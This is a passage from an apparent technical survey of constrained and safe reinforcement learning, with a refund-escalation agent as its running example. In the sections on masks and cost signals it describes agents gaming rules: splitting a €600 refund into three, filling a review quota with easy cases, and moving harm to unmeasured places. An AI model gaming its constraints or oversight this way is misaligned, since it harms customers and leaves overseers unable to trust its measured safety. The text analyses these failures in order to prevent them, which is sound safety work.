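The states $s$ come from the current policy and the actions $a$ from the new one. $A$ is the reward advantage and $A_C$ is the cost advantage. The two averages are *surrogates* for the exact reward and cost, which depend on the still unobserved states that the new policy would visit. The surrogates are accurate if the two policies are similar. The last condition keeps them similar by limiting $\bar D_{KL}$, the average KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities, to $\delta$. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*.

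Suppose the shop's agent escalates all risky requests and half of the 20 unusual ones, so it makes 1.7 errors a day against a limit of 2. For an unusual request, the cost advantage is −0.05 for escalating and +0.05 for acting. A policy that escalates only 40% of them would add 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.01 errors per unusual request, or 0.2 a day, for a total of 1.9. This prediction is exact because the agent's decisions don't affect which requests arrive. If customers wrote in again after a wrong decision, the new policy would face more complaints than the old data contain, and the prediction would be too low.

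With a neural network, CPO solves an approximate version of the problem. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost. Also estimate $g$ and $c$, the directions in which changing the network's parameters $\theta$ raises the surrogate reward and the surrogate cost fastest.
2. Propose new parameters $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha H^{-1}(g-\lambda c)$, where $H$ describes how quickly the policy changes as the parameters change. The step length $\alpha$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ are the solution of the approximate problem, so $\lambda$ depends only on the current round and not on a running total of violations.
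3. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, ignore the reward and take the longest allowed step in the direction $-H^{-1}c$, which lowers the cost. This is the *recovery* step.
4. Shorten the step if the surrogates show that the proposed policy breaks one of the conditions.

Suppose the trust region lets the agent change the share of unusual requests it escalates by at most 10 percentage points per round. If the share starts at 50%, CPO lowers it to 40% and then to 35%, where the agent makes exactly 2 errors, and stops there. If the share starts at 20%, the agent makes 2.3 errors, and no policy within the trust region meets the limit. The recovery step raises the share to 30%, and the next ordinary update raises it to 35%. With exact estimates, CPO avoids the oscillation that occurred with the ordinary multiplier.

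### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the policy solves the problem above exactly, its cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A policy that does harm at every single step would therefore satisfy the bound, so with these settings it guarantees nothing.

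The settings in the paper's experiments give an even looser bound. With $\gamma=0.995$ and the same $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, the allowed excess is 563, while the limits were between 0.1 and 10. Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 20,000 would lower the earlier excess of 140 to about 1 if $\varepsilon$ stayed the same, but training would be extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably stays within the limit, but they replaced it with CPO because its steps would be too small in practice. The bound is more informative for short tasks. With $\gamma=0.9$, which suits a task of about ten steps, it allows an excess of 1.3 out of a possible total of 10.

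The practical case for CPO therefore rests on experiments. In the original tests, simulated robots ran in circles or gathered objects, and CPO held the cost close to the limit in every environment. A multiplier method with the same trust region was less consistent. In one task, its cost was near the limit for about 350 updates, then rose sharply once the four-legged robot learned to run. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This removed nearly all of CPO's remaining cost above the limit.

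### Projecting the policy back within the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The first improves the reward within the trust region and ignores the cost limit. If the resulting policy exceeds the limit, the second step replaces it with the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, so PCPO does not need a separate recovery step.

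If the shop's agent escalates 20% of unusual requests, the first part lowers the share to 10%, because fewer escalations mean more reward. The second part then raises it to 35% in one step, while CPO would take two rounds. But the new policy is 15 points from the old one, outside the trust region, where the surrogates are less reliable. Yang and colleagues' guarantee reflects this by matching CPO's when the current policy meets the limit and becoming looser the further the current policy is above the limit.

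Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks, with a trust region a hundred times smaller than in the original CPO experiments. PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. Its results also depended on how it measured distance when finding the "closest" policy. When it compared network parameters, it met the limit more reliably in some tasks, but the reward fluctuated. When it compared action probabilities, it improved more steadily.

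### Simple multipliers in Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) compared CPO with ordinary multiplier methods on 18 Safety Gym tasks, with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. The table gives average reward and average cost above the limit, both relative to PPO trained without a limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
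| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO earned more reward largely because it broke the limit. Ray and colleagues attribute its violations to approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than those in the original CPO paper. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), described multiplier methods as "surprisingly better than CPO". Achiam, who led the work on CPO, also co-wrote this comparison.

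The comparison is limited because Ray and colleagues ran each method only three times per task, tuned the settings by hand and left out the safety margin that had helped CPO earlier. The multiplier methods also met the limit partly by achieving very little. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's relative reward was 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05. An agent that escalates every request would meet a limit on harm in the same way.

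Later work supports the finding that CPO often exceeds its limit. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), CPO exceeded the limit in all four test tasks, although it earned the most reward in two of them. The paper's method met the limit when it included a recovery update. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations problems, found no algorithm best at both earning reward and meeting constraints. Stooke and colleagues add that CPO's search for an acceptable step length takes a lot of computing time. For a new escalation problem, a multiplier method is therefore simpler to try first.

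### Staying within the limit throughout training

A stronger guarantee during training requires more knowledge at the start. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes a rough model of the environment with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe in every version of the environment consistent with that model. The algorithm samples many of these versions and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is within the limit in all the sampled versions. As new data rule out some versions, the algorithm can accept policies with more reward.

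Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof covers one kind of statistical model, the Gaussian process. For larger problems, they use groups of neural networks.

An agent that can escalate already has a safe policy to start from, which is to escalate everything, as long as staff have enough time and their own error rate is below the limit. The shop would also need a reliable upper bound on how often the agent gets each type of request wrong.

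### Shields and planning ahead

Ray and colleagues point out that an agent trained with standard methods has to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. If the designer already knows that an action is unacceptable, software can block it from the start of training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such software a *shield*. A shield can either offer the agent only safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The designer supplies a rule and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds all the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions certain to lead to one of those states.

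One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and an open valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close.

The shop has a similar problem if approving a return triggers an automatic payment an hour later. Blocking payments would be too late, so the shield has to block the approval.

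Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rule and block an action only if it could lead to a violation under the simplified model. The proof holds only if the model includes everything that can happen. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices itself.

### Turning a payment rule into a mask

A rule that depends only on the current state is simpler to enforce. Suppose the shop decides that staff must handle every refund request above €500. The software gives each action a mask value $m(s,a)$ of 1 if the rule allows it and 0 if not. For a request above €500, only escalating has the value 1. If the network gives each action a score $z_a$, its probability is

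$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_{a'}m(s,a')\,e^{z_{a'}}}.$$

If an agent's scores are 2 for paying, 0 for refusing and 1 for escalating, then without a mask it pays with a probability of 67%, refuses with 9% and escalates with 24%. For a request of €600, the mask rules out both paying and refusing, which raises the probability of escalating to 100%. If the rule only forbade paying more than €500, the agent could still refuse the request, and would do so with a probability of 27%.

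The mask works from the first step of training and for any scores, even if the network is badly trained or a customer's message has distorted the scores. It does not rely on an average or on the agent's confidence. However, the software must take the amount from the payment system, not from the agent's description of the request, and every way of making a payment must go through the mask.

The agent could also get around the rule by paying €600 as three refunds of €200, or by offering store credit or a replacement instead. Training may teach it to do this if resolved requests earn reward and escalations don't. The shop can stop split payments by adding each customer's recent total to the state and applying the rule to that total, but the shop has to anticipate each loophole. The rule also doesn't prevent wrong decisions on smaller amounts or mistakes by staff.

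The rule also takes up staff time. If 10 of the 70 routine requests are for more than €500, it adds 10 escalations a day and prevents only 0.1 errors on average, although those errors would be expensive.

### Blocking actions by predicted risk

No simple rule can identify a customer who isn't entitled to a refund. A *safety layer* uses a learned model to predict the cost of the agent's proposed action. If the predicted cost is too high, it substitutes a similar action with an acceptable predicted cost. For the shop's agent, the substitute could be to escalate. Dalal and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2018. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* uses a related check, which simulates several short futures and rejects an action if any of them enters a prohibited state. These checks don't prevent harm that the model fails to predict.

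Small risks can also add up. If the layer blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of error, the agent can still take 100 actions with a 4% chance each and make 4 errors on average. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a common type of shield has this weakness. It blocks an action that raises the risk too much compared with the safest option, but it does not bound the total risk.

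They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and avoid interfering with every safe policy. Suppose one of two customers, each equally likely, writes in each day, and granting either one's request is certain to cause a serious loss. The shop accepts at most a 50% chance of a loss each day. An agent that grants only the first customer's requests meets this limit, and so does one that grants only the second's. A shield sees only the customer who wrote in that day. If it interferes with neither of these agents, it must also allow an agent that grants both customers' requests and so causes a loss every day.

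The designer therefore has to choose which risks to allow. Heck and colleagues build shields that start out cautious and allow more actions as they process logged decisions, without exceeding the total risk allowed. These shields need exact transition probabilities and can require many logged decisions. The shop could use them for a small, well-understood process but not for free-form messages.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

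Adding the remaining budget $b_t$ to the state, as described earlier, turns a limit on the average day into one that holds every day. The software enforces it with a mask that depends on the budget:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t-c(s_t,a_t),\qquad\text{with } a_t \text{ allowed only if } c(s_t,a_t)\le b_t.$$

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* proves that the budget never falls below zero if the agent always has an action that uses none of it. When the budget limits escalations, acting without escalating meets this condition. Training can then use ordinary reinforcement learning without a multiplier, and the policy can become more selective about escalating as the budget runs down.

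Suppose the shop's agent has three escalations left. Each future request has a 70% chance of being routine, a 20% chance of being unusual and a 10% chance of being risky, and staff make no errors. Let $W_n(k)$ be the lowest expected number of errors on the next $n$ requests with $k$ escalations left. If the present request has a chance $r$ of error, acting leads to $r+W_n(k)$ errors on average and escalating leads to $W_n(k-1)$. The agent should therefore escalate if

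$$r>W_n(k-1)-W_n(k).$$

The right-hand side is the value of saving the escalation for later. With one escalation left and one more request to come, this value equals the average risk of that request, 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%. A computer can work backwards from there to longer periods. The table gives the chance of error above which the agent should escalate the current request.

| Requests still to come | Three escalations left | Two left | One left |
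|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 14.6% | 27.4% |
| 20 | 17.1% | 26.2% | 35.6% |

With three escalations left, the agent should always escalate a risky request. It should escalate an unusual request, which has a 10% chance of error, if 10 more requests will follow, but handle it alone if 20 will. It should escalate a routine request only if at most two more will follow. A fixed multiplier would set the same threshold in all of these situations.

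The experiments in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* suggest that it can help to have a separate part of the policy learn when to use a scarce resource. In the paper, one part of the policy decides whether to intervene and another decides how. This split policy earned more reward than a single policy with the same information about the budget whenever the budget was tight, and about the same reward when it was not.

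Two strict rules can conflict. If the agent has no escalations left when a customer asks for €600, the payment rule allows only escalation and the budget forbids it. The shop has to settle this beforehand, for example by not counting mandatory escalations or by letting the agent hold the request until the next day.

The agent can also have a budget for its estimated risk of harm. The budget starts each day at 2 expected errors. Acting on a routine request uses up 0.01, an unusual one 0.10 and a risky one 0.40, while escalating uses none. If the estimates are right, the expected number of errors is at most 2 every day, even when risky requests are more frequent than usual. The actual number can be higher.

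### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier methods, such as PPO-Lagrangian | Average total cost | On average, once training has converged | The limit and how to measure the cost |
| CPO and PCPO | Average total cost of each new policy | Approximately, after each update; the proven bound is often too loose to help | The same, and ideally a starting policy within the limit |
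| Sampling many possible environments | Average total cost | In every training episode, with high probability | A model with bounded error and a safe starting policy |
| Safety layer or predictive shield | Predicted cost of an action or the next few steps | At every step, if the predictions are right | A simulator or enough data to predict harm |
| Shield for a fixed rule | Any violation of the rule | At every step, during training and use | The rule and a model of everything that can happen |
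| Shield with a permitted risk | Probability of ever reaching a bad state | Over the whole task, for any policy | Exact transition probabilities |
| Action mask | Specific actions in specific states | At every step, during training and use | The facts the rule refers to, such as the amount of a payment |
| Budget in the state | Total cost of one episode | In every episode, during training and use | The cost of each action before the agent takes it, and an action that is always free |

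## Where the harm signal comes from and what happens when it is wrong

Every method so far needs a number for the harm each decision caused, but the shop never hears about some of the agent's mistakes. A designer also can't list in advance everything in a reply that might harm a customer. Developers can ask people to judge the harm in examples of the agent's work, then train a model to predict those judgements. Training then uses the predicted harm in place of the actual harm, so a limit on it protects customers only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

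### Labels on stretches of work

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the designer knows the limit but not the cost. Its method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), alternates between two stages. In the first, the current policy runs for several episodes, and an evaluator labels each segment of an episode unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. In the second, a network learns from the labels which actions are unsafe, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using a cost of 1 for those actions and 0 for the rest.

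A label on a long segment doesn't show which action did the harm. One approach is to multiply the estimated chances that each action was safe and compare the product with the label. Over hundreds of steps, however, the product is close to zero and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead gives every action the label of its segment. With enough data, the estimated chance that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ approaches

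$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the action occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF treats the action as unsafe if this is below one half. A harmless action that often occurs in bad segments gets a cost of 1, but a harmful action never gets a cost of 0. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. The proof requires correct labels, data on every situation, and actions that are either always safe or always unsafe in a given state.

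The shop's decisions don't meet the last condition. Even when the agent escalates the right 17 requests, it makes at least one error on 87% of days. If staff label whole days, acting on a routine request will happen mostly on days with an error and get a cost of 1, so the agent will learn to escalate everything. If staff label single requests, acting on even a risky one is right 60% of the time and gets a cost of 0, so the agent will never escalate. The shop should therefore label single requests and use $1-p_{\text{safe}}$ as the cost, which gives the error rates of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40, although the proof doesn't cover that version.

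In 7 of 11 simulated robot tasks, RLSF earned at least 80% of the reward of the best PPO-Lagrangian run trained with the true cost. The four hardest tasks needed a label for every step. To save labels elsewhere, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes with enough unfamiliar situations. In one comparison, this worked better than choosing episodes at random or by the network's uncertainty, with about the same number of labels. The learned cost also transferred from a simple robot to a four-legged one, which earned somewhat less reward than it did with the true cost. A shop that replaces its agent might likewise keep its cost model.

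Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, drop the assumption that the designer knows the limit. Their method, TraCeS, learns from one label per episode or part of an episode, which records only whether the total harm was acceptable. It splits the estimated probability of an acceptable episode into one factor per step:

$$P(\text{acceptable})=q_0\times q_1\times\cdots\times q_{T-1},\qquad 0\le q_t\le 1.$$

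Each factor $q_t$ is the probability of an acceptable episode after a step divided by the probability before it. If the chance that a day is acceptable falls from 98% to 49% when the agent pays a refund, that step has a factor of 0.5. Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum that PPO-Lagrangian can limit, so the cost of a step is $-\log q_t$, or 0.69 in this example. The designer chooses only the required share of acceptable episodes. Low and Kumar use 90%, which makes the limit on the total cost $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

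The learned cost of a step depends on what came before it. In the tests, the true limit was 25 units of harm, and the learned cost usually peaked when the running total reached 25. If the shop accepts 2 errors a day, the third error will be assigned most of the cost, although the first did just as much damage. The policy's state must therefore include a summary of the episode so far.

The table compares the two methods with PPO-Lagrangian, which knew the true cost and limit. It gives reward, with true cost in brackets.

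| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | TraCeS | Episodes labelled, RLSF | Episodes labelled, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 (23.5) | 14.3 (33.8) | 17.4 (11.3) | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 41.9 (1.6) | 43.2 (16.2) | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 2,221 (5.8) | 2,885 (19.5) | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,211 (24.1) | 15,227 | 5,735 |

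TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 in all 12 tasks, including eight that the table leaves out. Both methods started from a model that Low and Kumar had already trained on existing data. The shop would need almost 11 years to collect 4,000 whole days, so it would have to label conversations or single requests instead. In both papers, a script with access to the true cost supplied the labels, so the results don't show how well either method works when the labels come from people who tire, disagree or miss an error.

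### Harm scores learned from comparisons

People did supply the labels in an earlier line of work on chat assistants. Developers commonly train these with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a model learns to score them. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined this with a cost limit. Their crowdworkers marked each answer as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The other judgements trained a cost model $C$ by minimising

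$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

where $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless. A Lagrange multiplier then holds the average cost below a limit.

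After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). Even so, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds put only 70% of test pairs in the right order and classified 86% of answers correctly.

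A policy can meet a limit on its average cost and still give harmful answers, because very safe answers offset them. A limit on a count of errors does not have this flaw. Suppose a cost above zero means an answer is harmful. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero although the second answer is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's tests, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, but 9% of its answers had costs above zero.

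RePO replaces the cost with $\max(C,0)$, so a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one. No policy's expected cost can then be below zero, so Slater's condition fails. RePO therefore uses a penalty weight that rises with each violation, up to a cap, and never falls. It reduced the share of harmful answers to 4% and made the answers more helpful. However, the cost model used to train the policy also determined which answers counted as harmful. When GPT-4 judged a partly different set of prompts, it rated 72% of RePO's answers safe and 51% of Safe RLHF's. This supports ranking RePO above Safe RLHF on safety, but not the cost model's high absolute scores.

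Researchers disagree about whether to train the cost model on comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing two harmless answers forces the model to give one of them a higher cost. It gives two examples of safe replies that Safe RLHF's cost model classified as unsafe but a model trained directly on safe and unsafe labels classified correctly. However, Dai and colleagues had used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. For the shop, direct labels are the simpler choice because staff can usually tell whether a refund was due.

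Later work mostly changed the limit or the training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the same multiplier scheme to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. That second paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost as it generates an answer.

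### Predicting harm that comes later

A cost model scores what the agent has done, but some actions do their harm later, such as approving a return that triggers a wrong payment. A *safety critic* is a network $Q_C(s,a)$ that predicts the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves its prediction towards

$$c_t+\gamma\,Q_C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

the cost at this step plus the critic's own prediction for the next one.

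When harm is rare, the critic has few examples to learn from, and if it underestimates the risk, the agent can do damage before new data correct the estimate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) therefore trains the critic to overestimate harm. The training raises the predicted harm of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous.

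*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) explains, citing earlier work, that too much of this bias can stall learning. Inflated predictions can be almost equally high for every action, so training gets little information about which action is safer. Suppose the critic predicts an error chance of 60% for routine requests, 62% for unusual ones and 65% for risky ones. The shop's agent could then act on only three requests a day within its limit of 2 errors, and would have little reason to prefer routine ones.

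Their own tests show the distortion more clearly than the stalling. In a simulated driving task, a conservative critic's error in predicting how cost changed from place to place was 1.95, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic. The agent with the conservative critic still earned more reward in that task, and in four of the six tasks overall. Its clearest loss was in a robot-arm task, where average reward fell from 1.98 to −1.53 and cost rose, though results there varied widely.

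Bethell and colleagues propose adding most of the bias where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is above average. This cut the error in the driving task to 0.10. The agent earned more reward than with either of the other critics in four of the six tasks. In an escalation problem, such a critic would make the agent cautious about unfamiliar requests without inflating the estimated risk of routine ones.

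### Errors that nobody labels

Whether the agent escalates affects which labels the shop gets. When it escalates, staff supply an answer that the shop can compare with what the agent would have done, but when it acts, the shop might not check the result. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the unobserved ones, possibly wrongly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) adds that learning-to-defer methods can't handle this gap as they stand, because they need the right answer to every training case.

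The missing labels make overconfidence harder to correct than underconfidence. An agent that underestimates its accuracy escalates, finds that staff agree with it, and raises its estimate, but an agent that overestimates its accuracy acts without escalating and gets no label that could correct it. Suppose the agent is right on 60% of disputed deliveries and escalates the first five. There is an 8% chance that it would have been right on all five. If it then estimates its accuracy at 100%, it stops escalating disputes and gets no further labels to show that the estimate is too high.

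Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured this effect with language models that answered exam questions or passed them to a simulated expert who was always right but could have a queue. The model's confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. A greedy method used the observed accuracy at each confidence level. A pessimistic method used the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the record. After $N$ right answers out of $N$, this lower bound is

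$$(T\log T)^{-1/N}$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds. With $T=100{,}000$, five right answers out of five give a bound of only 6%. An agent with the shop's threshold of 90% would need 133 in a row before it acted alone.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B as regret, the extra penalty compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, plus a penalty for waiting.

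| Questions | Greedy | Pessimistic | Pessimistic, less cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 426 | 100 | 35 |
| NuminaMath (mathematics) | 1,057 | 424 | 108 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 2,237 | 100 | 40 |

The greedy method did worst on the medical questions, where agreement between samples was a poor guide to accuracy. Its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of questions, as expected of a method that never corrects its wrong estimates. The less cautious version did best because it needed less evidence before it accepted the model's answers.

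Another remedy is to escalate a few requests at random. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that starts with a set of possible rules and discards any rule when a random check reveals a mistake. If the learner checks 2% of the cases it could have decided, a faulty rule makes about 50 errors on average before a check reveals one. Checking twice as often halves that number but doubles the extra escalations. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of trade-off in general. Their goal is a rule that never errs. The shop accepts 2 errors a day, so it would have to use the checks to estimate error rates instead of discarding a rule after one mistake.

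### One wrong estimate in a hundred requests

Suppose the cost model estimates a 10% chance of error on risky requests when the true chance is 40%. It then assigns a 10% risk to 30 requests and a 1% risk to the other 70, so it predicts 3.7 errors if the agent never escalates. The agent has to prevent 1.7 of these to meet the limit of 2, which takes 17 escalations. The number of escalations, the predicted errors and the multiplier are the same as before.

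The real number of errors depends on which 17 requests the agent escalates. If it spreads them evenly over the unusual and risky requests, it escalates 11.3 unusual and 5.7 risky ones on average. The errors that remain are

$$70\times0.01+8.7\times0.10+4.3\times0.40=3.3.$$

The two types of request look equally dangerous to the agent, so it gains nothing by spreading its escalations evenly between them. If it earns slightly more reward for completing a risky request than an unusual one, it will escalate 17 unusual requests and no risky ones, which leaves 5.0 errors. Training can therefore make a wrong estimate more harmful by steering the agent towards decisions whose harm is underestimated.

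With an even spread, the shop can discover the problem from its escalations if it records the agent's proposed answers before staff reply. It would expect staff to overturn 1.7 of the 17 answers a day, but they would overturn 3.4. A worse estimate is harder to detect. If the model's risk estimate is 1%, the agent escalates only 8 requests, all unusual, and makes 5.9 errors instead of the predicted 2.0. Staff never see a risky request, and they overturn the agent's answers to the unusual ones exactly as often as predicted.

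Random checks would reveal the second problem. Staff could check 5% of the agent's 92 daily decisions in about 23 minutes a day. Over 20 days, they would check about 10 risky requests and find about 4 errors, compared with the 0.1 the model predicts. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) runs its random checks separately for each type of action, because some types are much more common than others. The shop could check a larger share of the risky requests, but only if it can identify them without relying on the faulty estimate.

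### Meeting the limit and missing its purpose

A policy can also exploit a flaw in the cost signal even if nobody has misjudged any type of request. Peng and colleagues rescale the reward and cost terms partly to stop language models from producing meaningless text that scores well on both. Collecting new labels during training helps because the policy changes and reaches situations the old labels don't cover. RLSF, TraCeS and Safe RLHF all do this.

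**Filling a quota with easy cases.** Suppose the shop requires staff to review at least 17 requests a day. The agent can comply by escalating 17 routine ones, which prevents only 0.17 errors a day and leaves 6.5. The shop should instead limit the remaining harm and check whether escalated requests are harder than the rest. Under the best policy, the agent would have got 28% of the escalated requests wrong, compared with 2.4% of those it kept. Under the policy that fills the quota, the figures are 1% and 7.9%. The closest experimental evidence is RePO's improvement over Safe RLHF, which came from no longer letting easy cases offset harmful ones.

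An agent can reduce its measured harm by moving harm to places nobody measures. The shop's accounts record only wrong payments, and customers wrongly refused a refund may complain to someone else. Suppose 6 of the 10 risky requests deserve a refund. Paying all 10 causes 4 errors, and refusing all 10 causes 6. If the harm cost counts only wrong payments, refusing all 10 has a harm cost of zero and needs no escalations.

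Labels on whole conversations can cover harms that the designer did not list, if the evaluator notices them. RLSF and TraCeS don't test this, because their simulated evaluators were scripted with the full definition of harm. A second remedy is to search for harms that the signal misses. Starting in the second round of Safe RLHF, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. Harmful answers became rarer over the following rounds, but the experiment did not separate the effect of these prompts from that of further training.

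**Rewarding the agent for human repairs.** A high combined success rate for the agent and staff can hide poor decisions by the agent. In one simulation, Saketos and colleagues counted every question passed to the expert as correct. The system passed on 49.6% of questions and reached 91.3% accuracy, so the language model was right on only about 83% of the questions it answered itself. If an agent earns full reward for a conversation that staff had to repair, training does not teach it to avoid the damage.

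The remedy is to score the agent's decisions separately from the final outcome, and to include any damage it did before handing over. Wang and colleagues separate the results this way for Taobao's support chats. When supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, 3.2 percentage points fewer customers had to make contact again than in similar chats handled entirely by people, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Ratings were 0.52 points lower than in those chats. Chats without any hand-over measure what the agent achieved alone. The study did not use these separate results to train the agent, so it does not show whether doing so would help.

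Separate scores also need a consistent rule for what counts as a good escalation. *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026) found that an automatic judge of telephone-support agents had no such rule. When an agent correctly traced a fault to a locked SIM card and handed the customer to a person who could unlock it, the judge sometimes recorded a success. In similar conversations, it recorded a failure only because the agent had handed the customer over. Hard tasks need escalation more often, so inconsistent scores would distort training most on the requests where the choice to escalate matters most.

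## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

The shop can correct a wrong refund, so a few errors are acceptable while its agent learns. Other mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from anything it has seen.

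Suppose the shop's agent gets two undocumented commands. One removes duplicates from the customer database, which makes every later request easier, and the other erases the database. If the agent tries one, it has a 50% chance of erasing the database, and it finds out only after the data is gone. If it tries neither, later requests never get easier. A staff member who knows the commands could tell the agent which is which in one answer.

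### Why trial and error fails

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with two possible environments. In the first, action $a$ always earns one point, while action $b$ leads to a *trap*, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must do badly in at least one, whatever rule it follows. Agents that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

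Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it regularly. Other guarantees compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present state, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad counts as performing perfectly.

The constrained methods in earlier sections also need mistakes to learn from. A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, and a cost model needs examples of harm. Neither helps if the agent's first mistake cannot be undone, such as erasing a database. The agent can learn what is harmful without causing harm by asking a mentor, but it then has to know when to ask.

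### The chance of never causing a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only goal is to avoid irreparable harm. In each round $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who acts according to a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product of the payoffs, so the agent's regret is

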